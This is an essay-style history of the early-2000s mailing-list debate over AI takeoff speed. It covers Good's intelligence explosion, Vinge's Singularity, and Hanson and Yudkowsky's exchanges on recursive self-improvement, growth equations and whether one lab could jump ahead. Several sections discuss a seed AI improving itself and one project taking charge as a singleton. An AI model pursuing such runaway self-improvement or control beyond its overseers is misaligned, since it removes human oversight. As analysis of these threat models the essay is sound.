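# Takeoff speed and the sudden jump to superintelligence from one research lab: the debate of the early 2000s

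## The question and the people who argued about it

In writing about artificial intelligence, takeoff is the transition from machines of roughly human ability to superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 1998 as an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Some authors define takeoff as starting earlier, when machines are still well below the human level. Around 2000, a small circle of programmers, philosophers, economists and science-fiction writers argued on two internet mailing lists, Extropians and SL4, about how the transition would go.

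The argument centred on a hypothetical case in which a company's AI system is a promising laboratory prototype in March and outthinks all of humanity put together by April. Everyone outside the company still has ordinary software, such as spreadsheets, web browsers and chess programs. Some people on the mailing lists thought something like this was the likely outcome once a program could rewrite its own design. Others expected a long run of intermediate systems first, which would be useful and widely used but well short of superintelligence, and they doubted that any one laboratory could get so far ahead of everyone else.

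### Good's explosion and Vinge's Singularity

The idea is older than the lists. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced it back to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably not take long to outstrip human powers. The classic statement came from the statistician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that later writers usually date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century,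 which had less than eleven months left when SL4 opened in February 2000.

Good's argument begins with a machine that already outperforms every person at every intellectual task. His famous passage does not say how long each redesign would take or how many such machines there might be. Both omissions matter a great deal to the scenario in which one lab jumps suddenly to superintelligence. For example, ten successive redesigns would take a century if each took ten years, but less than two weeks if each took an afternoon.

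People on the lists used two terms for the stage before Good's starting point. A seed AI is a program that starts below human ability and is built to understand and rewrite its own design. Recursive self-improvement is the process that is supposed to raise its ability, with each improvement making the system better at finding the next one. If that works, a laboratory only has to build a system that can improve itself into Good's machine, rather than build that machine directly.

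People on the lists called the whole subject the "Singularity", a word they took from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He argued by analogy that the change would be fast. Animals adapt roughly as fast as natural selection can work, because every experiment has to happen in the real world. Humans can run experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run such simulations faster still would gain a similar advantage over humans. Vinge wrote of a runaway "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and thought it might surprise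 even the researchers who set it off, who would have believed they were just adjusting some parameters.

Vinge's argument is pretty good support for a big change but weak support for a particular speed, since humans spent tens of thousands of years with brains that could run experiments internally before they built a city. He seems to have known that he was guessing. He said he had only analogies for what would follow a month or two after the event, or even a day or two.

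Vinge also listed four routes to superhuman intelligence in the essay. The first was a stand-alone thinking computer. The second was that large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users. The third was that interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users themselves counted as superhuman, and the fourth was that biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge used the term intelligence amplification, or IA, for raising human ability through networks and interfaces. The more common term now is intelligence augmentation, which usually covers implants too. He thought IA was very likely easier to achieve than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans.

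Vinge also distinguished between weak and strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-equivalent mind running on faster hardware, while a strongly superhuman one is better in kind. Vinge doubted that speed alone would produce the strong form, and asked whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. On this view, a company that bought a computer a million times faster would not automatically have a strongly superhuman mind.

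Nobody knew how far off the hardware was, either. Vinge reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that machines would match the raw power of a brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought that the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, which might leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. With estimates this far apart, people should have been wary of confident forecasts in either direction.

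### The lists and the people on them

Extropians was the older list. Max More, a philosopher and the president of the Extropy Institute, recalled in a message there that Perry Metzger had started it in 1991 (More, 2001). "Extropy" was the group's word for the opposite of entropy. The Observer (1995) described the Extropians as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians who wanted to go beyond the limits of biology. The archive behind *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* holds about 256,000 messages from twenty years.

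SL4 had a narrower purpose and was stricter. Its founder was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-described cognitive engineer who did more than anyone else on the lists to argue for the sudden jump. In April 1999 he had already announced a list for "Singularitarians" on which he approved each subscription (Yudkowsky, 1999). The first SL4 message was sent on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The initials stand for "Shock Level Four", from Yudkowsky's idea that people cannot think coherently about technology too many shock levels above what they already know. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, an early member recalls that SL4 split off from Extropians to discuss the most shocking material, and that general AI was the big topic. Two years after the list began, Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic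 focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" list, and said that it preferred advanced topics to going over the basics again. This preference probably kept the discussion at a high level, but it probably also left fewer people who doubted the basics, so agreement on SL4 is weaker evidence than agreement on Extropians would have been.

Yudkowsky also wanted an organisation. In September 1999, in *History of ExI and Foresight?* (Yudkowsky 1999), he asked the Extropians how such institutes had found their founders, funders and volunteers, adding "I'm sure you can guess why I want to know". On 27 July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. As Timelines records, its stated mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence"; in 2013 it took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute. From the summer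 of 2000, the leading advocate of the view that one project could make the jump to superintelligence was also running a project with that aim, so the argument had practical as well as academic stakes.

The participants had come together two years earlier, when Robin Hanson, an economist who was then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, tried to have the Singularity idea discussed properly. Hanson explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations on the subject tended to range so widely that nobody examined any one point for long. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept, including Good, Moravec, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. Anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

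Hanson's selection from those two weeks includes posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). The best guide to its participants is a mock-biblical account of the debate that Yudkowsky, who had turned nineteen a week before, posted on 18 September. In it, the Singularity appears to each man according to his profession. Vinge the mathematician sees self-reference and concludes that the future is unknowable. Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), sees complete control over matter and very fast minds. Hanson the economist sees one more revolution at a rapid but knowable pace. Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist, asks about probabilities. Yudkowsky, who loves intelligence, sees it tearing down the foundations of the world. He wrote that many of them knew the other men's subjects only as amateurs, and that each trusted his own subject most.

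This is partly true. The people who worked in software or nanotechnology tended to expect a fast change, and the economist kept asking for a growth rate. Other regulars fit the pattern less well. Hal Finney was a programmer who defended some of Vinge's reasoning without committing to an explosion, More and Bostrom were philosophers, and Damien Broderick was an Australian science-fiction writer. Yudkowsky thought the pattern supported his view. He said he couldn't think of a major technologist in the field who had heard of the "Strong Singularity" and preferred the soft one. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, asked whether all these people meant the same thing by the phrase, and why, if so many agreed, he could find no coherent analysis of it in an edited publication.

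### Vinge's bet of September 1998

Hanson had hoped to limit the discussion to Vinge's claims, and Vinge was claiming less than his readers thought. In his reply to the commentators, Vinge started from two propositions, neither of them about the speed of change. The first was that superhuman intelligence looked like a plausible eventuality if technical progress continued for another few years. The second was that its existence would bring forms of progress qualitatively harder to understand than past advances.

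Vinge (1998) introduced the question of speed on 16 September, in a post in *Singularity* that divided the future into three scenarios "for planning purposes": the Singularity does not happen, or happens without anyone recognising it; there is a hard takeoff; or there is a soft takeoff. He did not say how long either kind of takeoff would last. Later writers did, and a hard takeoff is now usually defined as one that takes minutes to months, too fast for people to steer, while a soft one takes years or decades and leaves society time to respond.

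Then he ranked the possibilities, from most to least probable, while remarking that to bet at all was "really foolish now":

1. a very hard takeoff "with fine-grained distribution";
2. no Singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity;
3. intelligence amplification, tied with
4. "Metaman", Gregory Stock's name for a global organism made up of people and their machines, from which Vinge expected a very gentle takeoff.

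The first entry is easy to misremember. By fine-grained distribution Vinge meant systems made of a great many small linked processors, a line of development that he said had impressed him a lot since 1993. In another post three days later, he imagined scaling such systems up until some of their shifting processes had human power or more, which he thought would do weird things to the notion of a persistent self. An early form of the idea appears in his 1993 essay, where he remarked that with computers embedded everywhere and networked, it might seem as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened. Thousands of firms and households would own the pieces of such a mind. Vinge's favourite hard takeoff was therefore very hard, but it did not happen in a single machine in a laboratory, and anyone who cites him for the picture of a lone company is adding the company themselves. He did write "high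 possibility of a hard takeoff" next to AI in his list of mechanisms, but an ordinary AI project has no line of its own in the ranking, which ends with a row of dots at number five.

His second entry was a real possibility given what AI could do at the time. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and engineers relied on programs to lay out computer chips and simulate them before manufacture. But Deep Blue could only play chess, and no program could hold an open-ended conversation or learn a new job without a team of people programming it to do so.

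Hanson answered the same day with "O.K. Uncle". He complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come once there were superhumans. Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast the changes would come were not part of the concept, Hanson said, and Vinge would not elaborate on them or defend them. Hanson was a little hard on Vinge, who had been open about speculating, but he was right about the state of the argument. He turned to Yudkowsky, the only person on the list who offered a mechanism for explosive growth, and their exchange over self-improvement set the form of the debate for years.

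### Fast, discontinuous, local

People on the lists called the end result of a takeoff a "Jupiter Brain". The term literally means a hypothetical computer with about the mass of Jupiter, but people also used it loosely for any mind vastly beyond the human. A Jupiter Brain in the loose sense might conceivably run on hardware the company already owns, whereas a literal one needs a planet's worth of matter and the energy and time to rearrange it.

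The term "hard takeoff" has a worse ambiguity. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference page from a later forum, defines a hard takeoff as one that is abrupt, local and takes minutes, days or months. Vinge's very hard takeoff would not qualify, because it was happening everywhere at once. The definition combines three separate claims, and the scenario of a sudden jump at one company needs all three to be true.

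Mitchell Porter noticed at the time that answering one of the questions does not settle the others. On the last day of the 1998 discussion, he joked that he had discovered what would happen at the Singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. His results were that change would go on accelerating forever, that there was a "big win" waiting for the first human-level AIs or uploads (human minds copied into computers), and that Bostrom's singleton thesis was correct. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level.

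Speed is a matter of calendar time, and a takeoff could be fast without a sudden jump in ability or one lab far ahead of the rest. For example, AI might improve along a steepening curve for years, in dozens of firms that copy each other's methods, and then go from human ability to superintelligence in six months. Each week's systems would be slightly better than the previous week's, roughly as expected from the curve, and would be on sale in forty countries. Measured by speed, this would still be a hard takeoff.

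A discontinuity is a jump in ability far larger than the previous trend would have produced in the same time. Suppose a mathematician publishes a theorem, and within a year every laboratory's programs go from the competence of a clerk to that of a good scientist, a gain that would have taken thirty years at the old rate. Progress then returns to its old pace, and reaching superintelligence takes another fifty years. Development has skipped a whole range of intermediate systems, but the takeoff is soft, and no single project has exclusive use of the theorem because it was published.

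In a local takeoff, one project outgrows the rest of the world. This can happen slowly and smoothly. If a company began with a thousandth of the combined ability of the rest of the world (however one would measure that) and grew by 30 per cent a year while the rest grew by 5, it would draw level after about 32 years and then pull ahead. It could sell useful products throughout and never do anything surprising. Taking charge of everybody else would be a further step, and the result would be a singleton. Yudkowsky later treated local takeoff as a separate question, in a section of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* called "Local versus Distributed Intelligence Explosions".

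The claims are logically separate, but they support each other. A project with a six-month lead over its rivals can reach superintelligence alone if the whole transition takes six weeks. If it takes six years, the rivals have time to copy what works, hire away the staff and catch up, unless something other than the head start stops them.

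## Hanson and Yudkowsky on runaway self-improvement, 1998

Hanson and Yudkowsky had been arguing for more than a week when Hanson gave up on getting a theory of explosive growth from Vinge. The argument began with Max More's comment on Vinge's concept. More wrote that he had no doubt human-level AI would come at some point, but he doubted that it would lead immediately to drastically superintelligent thinkers. On 7 September, in *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) called this the best objection so far and tried to answer it with a model of how a seed AI would develop.

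The model has three quantities: power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the raw speed of the computer, and efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets out of a given amount of power. Intelligence includes the ability to write good code, so a more intelligent AI can make itself more efficient and become more intelligent still on the same computer. Whether this loop continues depends on the size of each gain compared with the one before. Yudkowsky used the term "Transcend Point" for the stage at which each gain produces another large enough to keep the loop going.

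Yudkowsky guessed that an AI's self-improvement would run away once it understood program architecture, meaning how the parts of a large program fit together, because it could then redesign itself instead of just tidying its code. He expected the AI to get stuck just short of this point and then improve in a sharp "snap". It would go from below human ability to well above it, reaching a level where it could invent nanotechnology or some other way of quickly producing huge amounts of computing power.

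Yudkowsky also gave a reason for More's doubt. All humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, which might be a coincidence but might also mark a barrier that every mind runs into. He answered that whether an AI stalled at that level depended on how much spare computing power it had. If human programmers are clumsier than evolution, the first seed AI might need a hundred times the power of a brain just to be crude and barely conscious. Once it had made itself as efficient as a brain, its old intelligence would need only 1 per cent of the machine, and it could use the other 99 per cent to become more intelligent. If the programmers are better than evolution, the AI might match a human on a tenth of a brain's power and have nothing in reserve. In that case, even this early argument for a sudden jump allowed that the AI could stay at the human level for years, through two or three more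 doublings of hardware, though he put the upper limit at ten years.

### Hanson's question

Hanson replied the next day, asking what Yudkowsky based his conclusions on, if not other cases in which intelligence had grown. If smartness means how much someone knows and can do, as a six-year-old might think, people today are vastly more intelligent than their ancestors of a hundred thousand years ago. Hanson drew three lessons from how that happened. First, people try the easy, large improvements first, which offsets the advantage that smarter creatures have in making any given improvement. Second, growth is social, because the whole world economy improves together rather than a single creature improving itself. Third, easy, large improvements are very rare, so growth mostly comes from accumulating small ones. He therefore asked why an isolated seed AI should find "a very long stream of easy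 big win improvements" in its own design.

An hour later Yudkowsky answered that analogies didn't apply, because nature contains no self-enhancing intelligences. Evolution optimised humanity, whereas a seed AI would optimise itself. He argued that progress would be easy when each gain in intelligence was enough to sustain further gains, and very hard when it wasn't. The AI would therefore alternate between sharp jumps and bottlenecks, improving slowly only when human programmers stepped in or somebody added computers.

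Hanson objected that human culture already fits the description of C optimising C. Human genes have hardly changed in 50,000 years, but cultures choose what to teach their young and so change themselves. Yudkowsky's most useful reply came in a message to Finney about something else. Improving humans, he wrote, is a two-stage cycle in which technology enhances minds and those minds then enhance technology, and the surgical methods he knew of needed years of lead time and had to begin in infancy. A pure AI has a one-stage cycle. This is a real difference, since an AI that edits its own code doesn't have to wait for children to grow up. But it shows only that each cycle could be short, and a short cycle can still produce very little improvement.

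On 17 September Hanson listed about ten processes by which intelligence or something like it grows, among them the evolution of the biosphere, the world economy, animal learning, cities, science, AI research and computer hardware, and asked Yudkowsky which he would accept as relevant. "None, of course," Yudkowsky replied. He held that analogies were worthless on both sides and that the valid reasons for his hypothesis were accessible only through technical knowledge. This position was awkward because he had cited the printing press himself nine days earlier. He also gave little answer to Hanson's other question, about what could count as empirical support for the theory.

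### Recursive Moore's law

Hanson looked for a more definite argument on Yudkowsky's website and found one in the essay *Staring into the Singularity*. On 18 September he quoted it to the list as the closest thing he had seen to a coherent case for explosive growth.

The argument starts from Moore's law, the observation that computer performance doubles every couple of years. Suppose that computers reach human equivalence and take over the research that makes computers faster. They need two years for the first doubling. Now they think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one calendar year, and the doubling after that takes six months. The total time is

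2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4 years.

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the total time never exceeds four years. The tenth doubling would take about a day and a half. At the four-year mark, the computers' speed would in theory be infinite.

Hanson wasn't sure whose computing power was supposed to set the pace of hardware improvement, so he considered two possibilities. The first was the combined thinking power of all humanity and its computers. But humanity grew enormously over periods when computing hardware didn't improve at all, and although the population had tripled since 1930, the hardware doubling time had not changed to match. The second was only the thinking that goes into hardware research. In that case, the doubling time should have shrunk over the previous half-century in proportion to the growth in the number of hardware researchers. Hanson believed it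 hadn't, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He also doubted that putting many people into computer research in 1700 would have helped much, or that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

These objections are good, but they don't quite address Yudkowsky's example, because Hanson's evidence is about having more researchers rather than faster ones. Two teams working in parallel will duplicate some of each other's work, and neither can start from results that the other hasn't reached yet. A single team running at double speed has neither problem, but it still has to wait for anything outside the computer that doesn't speed up with it. If every doubling also needed three months in a chip factory that nobody could speed up, the doubling time would level off at three months, and growth would be rapid and exponential but would not reach infinity in a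 finite time.

Yudkowsky said he had meant the example as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a plausible situation, since nothing justified continuing the doublings forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He still thought it useful as a "least-case argument" that once machines can influence the speed of progress, people can no longer predict that speed from the human record. In the same message, he said that with a brain's worth of computing power and a Manhattan Project behind him, he thought he could have an AI of transhuman scientific ability within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between one hour and one year later.

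Damien Sullivan, another regular, pointed out that the feedback in the example already existed. Engineers used each generation of chips to design the next, and he doubted they could build current chips without the earlier ones. He could see why progress would be exponential but not why it would be explosive. Finney had made much the same argument on the list in October 1996. He said computer performance was growing by 30 or 40 per cent a year, and that the industry needed the feedback from better chips just to sustain that rate, because engineers make the easiest improvements first and later ones take more effort.

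### The growth equation

Sullivan's distinction between exponential and explosive is easier to see in a simple equation. Let y be the AI's ability, however one measures it, and suppose that the rate of improvement depends on the ability already reached:

dy/dt = y^k, starting from y = 1 at t = 0.

The exponent k measures the returns to ability. If k is 1, an AI that becomes twice as able improves twice as fast. If k is 2, it improves four times as fast, and if k is 1/2, only about 1.4 times as fast. For any k other than 1, the solution is y^(1−k) = 1 + (1−k)t, and for k = 1 it is an exponential.

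| k | Solution | Type of growth | y at t = 0.9 | y at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | y = (1 + t/2)² | polynomial | 2.1 | 36 |
| 1 | y = e^t | exponential | 2.5 | about 22,000 |
| 2 | y = 1/(1 − t) | blow-up in finite time | 10 | none: y is infinite at t = 1 |

Recursive Moore's law has the same form as the third case, but the growth is slower. If s is the speed of the computers and t is the time in years, the doublings in the example all lie on the curve s = 4/(4 − t), which satisfies ds/dt = s²/4.

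Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved the equation for exponents just above 1. He wrote the exponent k as (n + 1)/n and found that the solution becomes infinite at t = n, which is t = 10 for k = 1.1 and t = 100 for k = 1.01. Any exponent above 1 therefore produces a singularity eventually. Moravec remarked that he had been surprised that merely setting the exponent to 2 produced one. In practice, a singularity means that growth keeps speeding up until something the equation leaves out limits it, since nothing physical becomes infinite.

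Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about the value of the exponent k, although neither wrote the equation with an exponent in these posts. Hanson's lessons from history imply that k is 1 or less, since each gain in ability goes partly or wholly into coping with harder problems. In late September he wrote that growth is slower than exponential if the rate of improvement is a concave function of intelligence (one that rises ever less steeply). If the function is convex, he wrote, growth is faster than exponential, although it may still be very slow for a long time. He asked Yudkowsky why a strongly convex function was more realistic.

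Yudkowsky needs k to be greater than 1 over at least part of the range. On 24 September he went further in *AI big wins* (Yudkowsky, 1998), claiming that for any reasonable function f, the equation y' = f(y) yields a curve that is "either flat or sharp". This is mathematically wrong, since the first row of the table is a reasonable function and its curve is neither. Two weeks earlier, he had also told the list that he would bet all his worldly possessions that an AI would not follow an equation of this kind. He had written it down to show that other people's analogies had the wrong form, because in them the rate of progress depends on something outside the thing that is progressing. He predicted a rate of improvement close to zero at some levels of ability and enormous at others, which no single value of k describes. That is probably more realistic than a smooth curve, but it is harder to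 test, because a program that has been stuck for ten years fits the prediction about as well as one that has just taken off.

In the same message of 24 September, Yudkowsky offered a second equation. If intelligence stays constant, technology T grows exponentially, with dT/dt = T. If technology also raises intelligence, he thought dT/dt = e^T more realistic. Starting from T = 0, the solution is T = −ln(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Hanson replied that "I think a more realistic model is" was not much of an argument. He added that even an equation of this form could take centuries to produce substantial growth, depending on its constants, and that it looked very close to recursive Moore's law. The two are equivalent if T is the logarithm of computing speed s, because dT/dt = e^T then becomes ds/dt = s². Within hours Yudkowsky agreed that his equation was "just as worthless" as the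 Moore's law argument and asked to return to his main point, the feedback.

Hanson's remark about constants matters because the table has no units of time. If one unit is 500 years, the explosive curve takes 450 years to reach ten times its starting value. If one unit is an hour, even the slower curve with k = 1/2 multiplies ability by about 7,000 in a week, which would be a hard takeoff. The exponent determines the shape of the curve but not its speed. When Yudkowsky argued that enough intelligence would lead to nanotechnology and then to a planet-sized computer, Hanson replied that an argument about eventual consequences was no substitute for one about rates.

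### The list of ideas

Yudkowsky's feedback argument was more careful than his equations. He explained that he had replaced "efficiency" with "optimization", meaning the speed and compactness of the AI's code, and he held power fixed. Hanson put this into symbols. At any moment the AI can work on its power P, its optimization O or its intelligence I, and its success at each is some function of all three. Yudkowsky accepted this with a quibble and then focused on one function, C, which gives the gain in intelligence. The AI makes a first gain C(P, O, I), adds it to its intelligence, makes a second gain, and so on. The AI has hit a bottleneck if these gains add up to little and has made a breakthrough if they add up to a lot.

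A numerical example helps show why Yudkowsky expected extremes. Suppose the first gain is 10 per cent of the AI's starting intelligence. If each later gain is half the one before, the total comes to 20 per cent and the programmers hardly notice. If each is nine-tenths of the one before, the AI ends up twice as intelligent as it began. If each is a little larger than the one before, there is no limit. A small change in the ratio between successive gains makes a very large difference to the outcome, so he had some reason to think steady progress would be unusual. But a ratio slightly above 1 need not look explosive. If the ratio is 1.03 and each step takes a year, the AI improves much like an economy growing at 3 per cent a year.

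On 24 September, Hanson complained that the world has had positive feedback for a long time without any break with history. He also noted in *AI big wins* (Hanson 1998) that people have long been able to redesign AI programs. The next day he offered a model in which an AI keeps a list of ideas for improving itself, and each idea either fails or makes the AI 10 per cent better. A better AI tests and implements any given idea faster. But because it tries the most promising ideas first, it has to go through more and more ideas to find one that works, and each takes more effort. Hanson asked why the AI should improve faster than the problems get harder.

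The outcome depends on the balance between these two forces. Suppose the AI works 10 per cent faster after every success. If the work needed for the next success also grows by 10 per cent each time, successes arrive at a constant rate and growth is exponential. If the work grows by 20 per cent, each wait is longer than the last and ability grows not much faster than linearly. If it grows by only 5 per cent, the waits shrink, and all of them together add up to 22 times the first. The explosion then arrives in about three weeks if the first wait is one day, but takes 220 years if the first wait is ten years.

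"Now _that's_ the kind of argument I wanted to hear!" Yudkowsky wrote. He accepted the model for an AI at a fixed level of intelligence but denied that it was complete. He thought a given version of an AI would either use up its potential in a few hours or get stuck in a run that would take centuries, and the programmers would then change something and restart it. Two days earlier, he had said it would be a remarkable coincidence if a major jump happened at just the speed that looks slow and steady to humans. He overstated the coincidence. The range from one hour to 300 years covers between six and seven powers of ten, and one to thirty years makes up nearly a quarter of that. Programmers also choose their hardware and methods, and people tend to choose experiments that finish while they're still around to see the result, a point Yudkowsky partly conceded.

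Yudkowsky also answered Hanson's point about social growth. Human progress is fairly steady, he argued, because a society contains many kinds of mind: plodders, competent researchers, and a supergenius every few generations who gets everyone past the latest obstacle. An AI is more like a single person. If all the world's physicists were linked and equally able, they would not reach Newton's theory of gravity until all of them were Newtons, and they would then stay Newtons for centuries until all of them became Einsteins. He compared the AI to a climber on a ladder where each rung lengthens the climber's arms. A climber who can't reach the next rung after a few tries will probably hang there until a human gives a boost. The comparison is a good one, but it depends on the project running one mind of uniform ability. A laboratory could run many different programs and let them share their results,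 restoring the variety that Yudkowsky thought kept human progress steady.

Hanson replied that his model also applied to redesigning the architecture, since the programmers would have a list of ideas for that too and would start with the best. Yudkowsky said that Hanson had misunderstood which levels he meant. He meant the levels that the AI pushes itself through, and he wrote that it can come up with a new list each time its intelligence jumps. This was his most important point in the exchange, because a new list might have easy items at the top again. On 28 September Hanson granted that the AI could add to its list and re-rank it, but he said that economies, sciences and the other familiar cases do so too, and that this had rarely led to growth faster than exponential. He remarked that they seemed to be going in circles.

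In 1998, Hanson and Yudkowsky had found the right question, which was how quickly a smarter mind finds new improvements compared with how quickly it uses up the good ones. They resumed the quarrel in 2008. Yudkowsky later identified "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which is more or less what Hanson had asked him about in 1998.

### Better at what?

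All of this assumes that intelligence is a quantity that can be put into an equation, which Finney questioned on 11 September. In Yudkowsky's scenario, one machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one still. "But better at what?" asked Finney. If each machine is better only at designing the next, the improvement is meaningless. IQ tests might work for the early stages, but the machines would outgrow them and have to write harder tests for their successors, and it isn't obvious how anyone judges an intelligence greater than their own. One could ask for a machine that solves week-long problems in a day, but that measures speed, and Finney thought that more intelligent people also understand things that others can't handle at all.

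Finney also worried that the machines might specialise. Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's science fiction features creatures called Browns, idiot-savant engineers who can build anything very quickly. A series of AIs that selected only for design skill might end up like them. Finney pointed out that "self-improving" was a slightly misleading description, since each machine would be designing a different machine that it only partly understood. If one machine developed a hobby, it might skew the skills of all the later ones towards something like a superhuman version of inventing anagrams.

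His last suggestion is the most damaging to the idea of an explosion. Intelligence may turn out to be a matter of searching through possible solutions, and the computing required rises steeply as the search looks further ahead. If a problem offers ten options at every step, looking one step further takes ten times as much computing. A machine ten times faster would then be only modestly better at solving problems. Computing power could therefore grow explosively, as in recursive Moore's law, while the machines' abilities grew gradually.

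Yudkowsky conceded on 24 September that intelligence is not well defined. He proposed focusing on narrower, measurable abilities, such as particular programming tasks or the molecular engineering that an AI would need for nanotechnology. That is a reasonable answer to "better at what?", and it fits his theory, in which writing code drives the self-improvement loop. But it leaves open how good an AI that excelled at code would be at everything else, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires it to be good at practically everything.

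### EURISKO, Cyc and the first modern humans

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about analogies, but each thought that EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, supported his side. EURISKO used heuristics, or rules of thumb, including some for finding better heuristics, which made it the nearest thing to a seed AI that anybody had built. Yudkowsky counted it among the handful of big wins in a history of AI that he otherwise described as "a vast wasteland of useless failures". His other examples were the HEARSAY II speech program, David Marr's theory of vision, neural networks and Copycat, a program that made analogies.

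Hanson argued that if most progress in AI came from half a dozen big insights, someone could write them all on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Because this is very far from true, he concluded that there must be many small insights that take years to learn. Yudkowsky responded by writing the page, with a sentence or so for each of his big insights. He added that the essential insight of general relativity can be stated in two sentences but takes years to understand, meaning that it is one large insight and not many small ones. But he also said that it is an insight into science, a very complex structure that contains many small insights, which concedes much of Hanson's point.

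They also disagreed about what Lenat had learned from writing EURISKO. He had gone on to Cyc, an attempt to give a computer common sense by collecting a vast number of small pieces of knowledge. According to Hanson, Lenat had concluded that researchers had already found most of the big wins and that progress now depended on collecting knowledge this way. Yudkowsky replied, "Lenat's wrong." He thought Lenat had succeeded with one big insight and then failed with many small ones, since Cyc had failed all its major goals.

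Even if Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, its failure shows only that one way of accumulating small things didn't work, not that there are more big wins to find. EURISKO doesn't settle the question either. Yudkowsky later mentioned that it and Lenat's earlier program AM had each produced an initial spurt of ideas and then levelled off. This could be because they were below the Transcend Point, as Yudkowsky's theory implies, or because they had used up the easy ideas, as Hanson's does. Telling the two explanations apart would require a program that levelled off, redesigned itself and then had a second spurt without human help, and nobody had one in 1998.

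The evidence from biology was also mixed. Yudkowsky had come across a news item about a mathematical model of evolution by a biologist named Orr, in which adaptation comes from a few large mutations and many small ones, and thought it supported his idea of breakthroughs and bottlenecks. Hanson looked at the paper's assumptions. According to the summary that Yudkowsky quoted back to him, the model assumes that the best possible design changes suddenly and then stays fixed while the population moves towards it, in large steps at first and then in progressively smaller ones. Hanson thought AI research followed the same pattern. In his view, researchers had found the big concepts early and fewer and fewer since, apart from some that had to wait for faster computers, and none was large enough to make AI programs ten times more productive on average. He suggested, somewhat unkindly, that Yudkowsky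 expected big wins because he had untested designs of his own, and that this was typical of young people when they first get into AI.

Yudkowsky's favourite example was the rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, which he described as a very sharp event after eons of stability. Hanson answered that it was sharp only compared with a million years, and that such breakthroughs seem to have changed the rate of growth, not the level. The Cro-Magnons began to multiply and invent things faster than their predecessors had, but their numbers did not increase a hundredfold in a few years. The same goes for writing and the printing press. Hanson concluded that history gives some support to the idea that growth will speed up again, but very little to "AI gods in a few weeks".

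This was Hanson's best historical point, and Yudkowsky's reply to it was better than his handling of Cyc. Evolution had made people smarter, he said, and smarter people had produced faster growth in culture and population, but being smarter had not sped up evolution or made people smarter still. On this account, intelligence did jump, and the jump changed the growth rate of everything that depends on intelligence. If an AI could also use its intelligence to make itself smarter, the Cro-Magnons would be a poor guide to what happened next. This is a fair criticism of Hanson's analogy, but Yudkowsky's example isn't evidence for such feedback either, since by his own account there was none in the human case.

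### Growth modes

Hanson's own theory of growth allowed for more dramatic change than his objections to Yudkowsky might suggest. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), published three months before the exchange, he described two ways in which a world economy can grow. In the familiar slow mode, human impatience limits investment, because people prefer to spend money now and will save only for a certain return. In the fast mode, returns are so high that only the world's total wealth limits investment. Based on historical trends, he expected a switch to the fast mode in about a century and a half. A single new technology might bring it sooner, but only if it greatly raised the returns on investment.

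Hanson's 2000 paper "Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes" fitted curves to estimates of world production over two million years. It describes three modes of growth in the human economy, with doubling times of about 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. The world as a whole has grown more slowly than the industrial rate because industry has not completely replaced farming. Growth within each mode is exponential (k = 1 in the equation above), but the growth rate jumped by a factor of about 250 at the first transition and about 140 at the second. If a fourth mode arrived with a jump of similar size, the economy would double every nine to sixteen days.

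Hanson's forecast was possibly as fast as a hard takeoff, since an economy that doubles every two weeks grows about a thousandfold in twenty weeks. It also had a discontinuity of a kind, because the growth rate would jump far above its old trend, although output would climb from its existing level. But the forecast had no single winner, since the growth in his data is that of the whole world economy, in which everybody trades with and copies everybody else. Yudkowsky's seed AI, which he later designed in much more detail, was supposed to produce such growth by itself.

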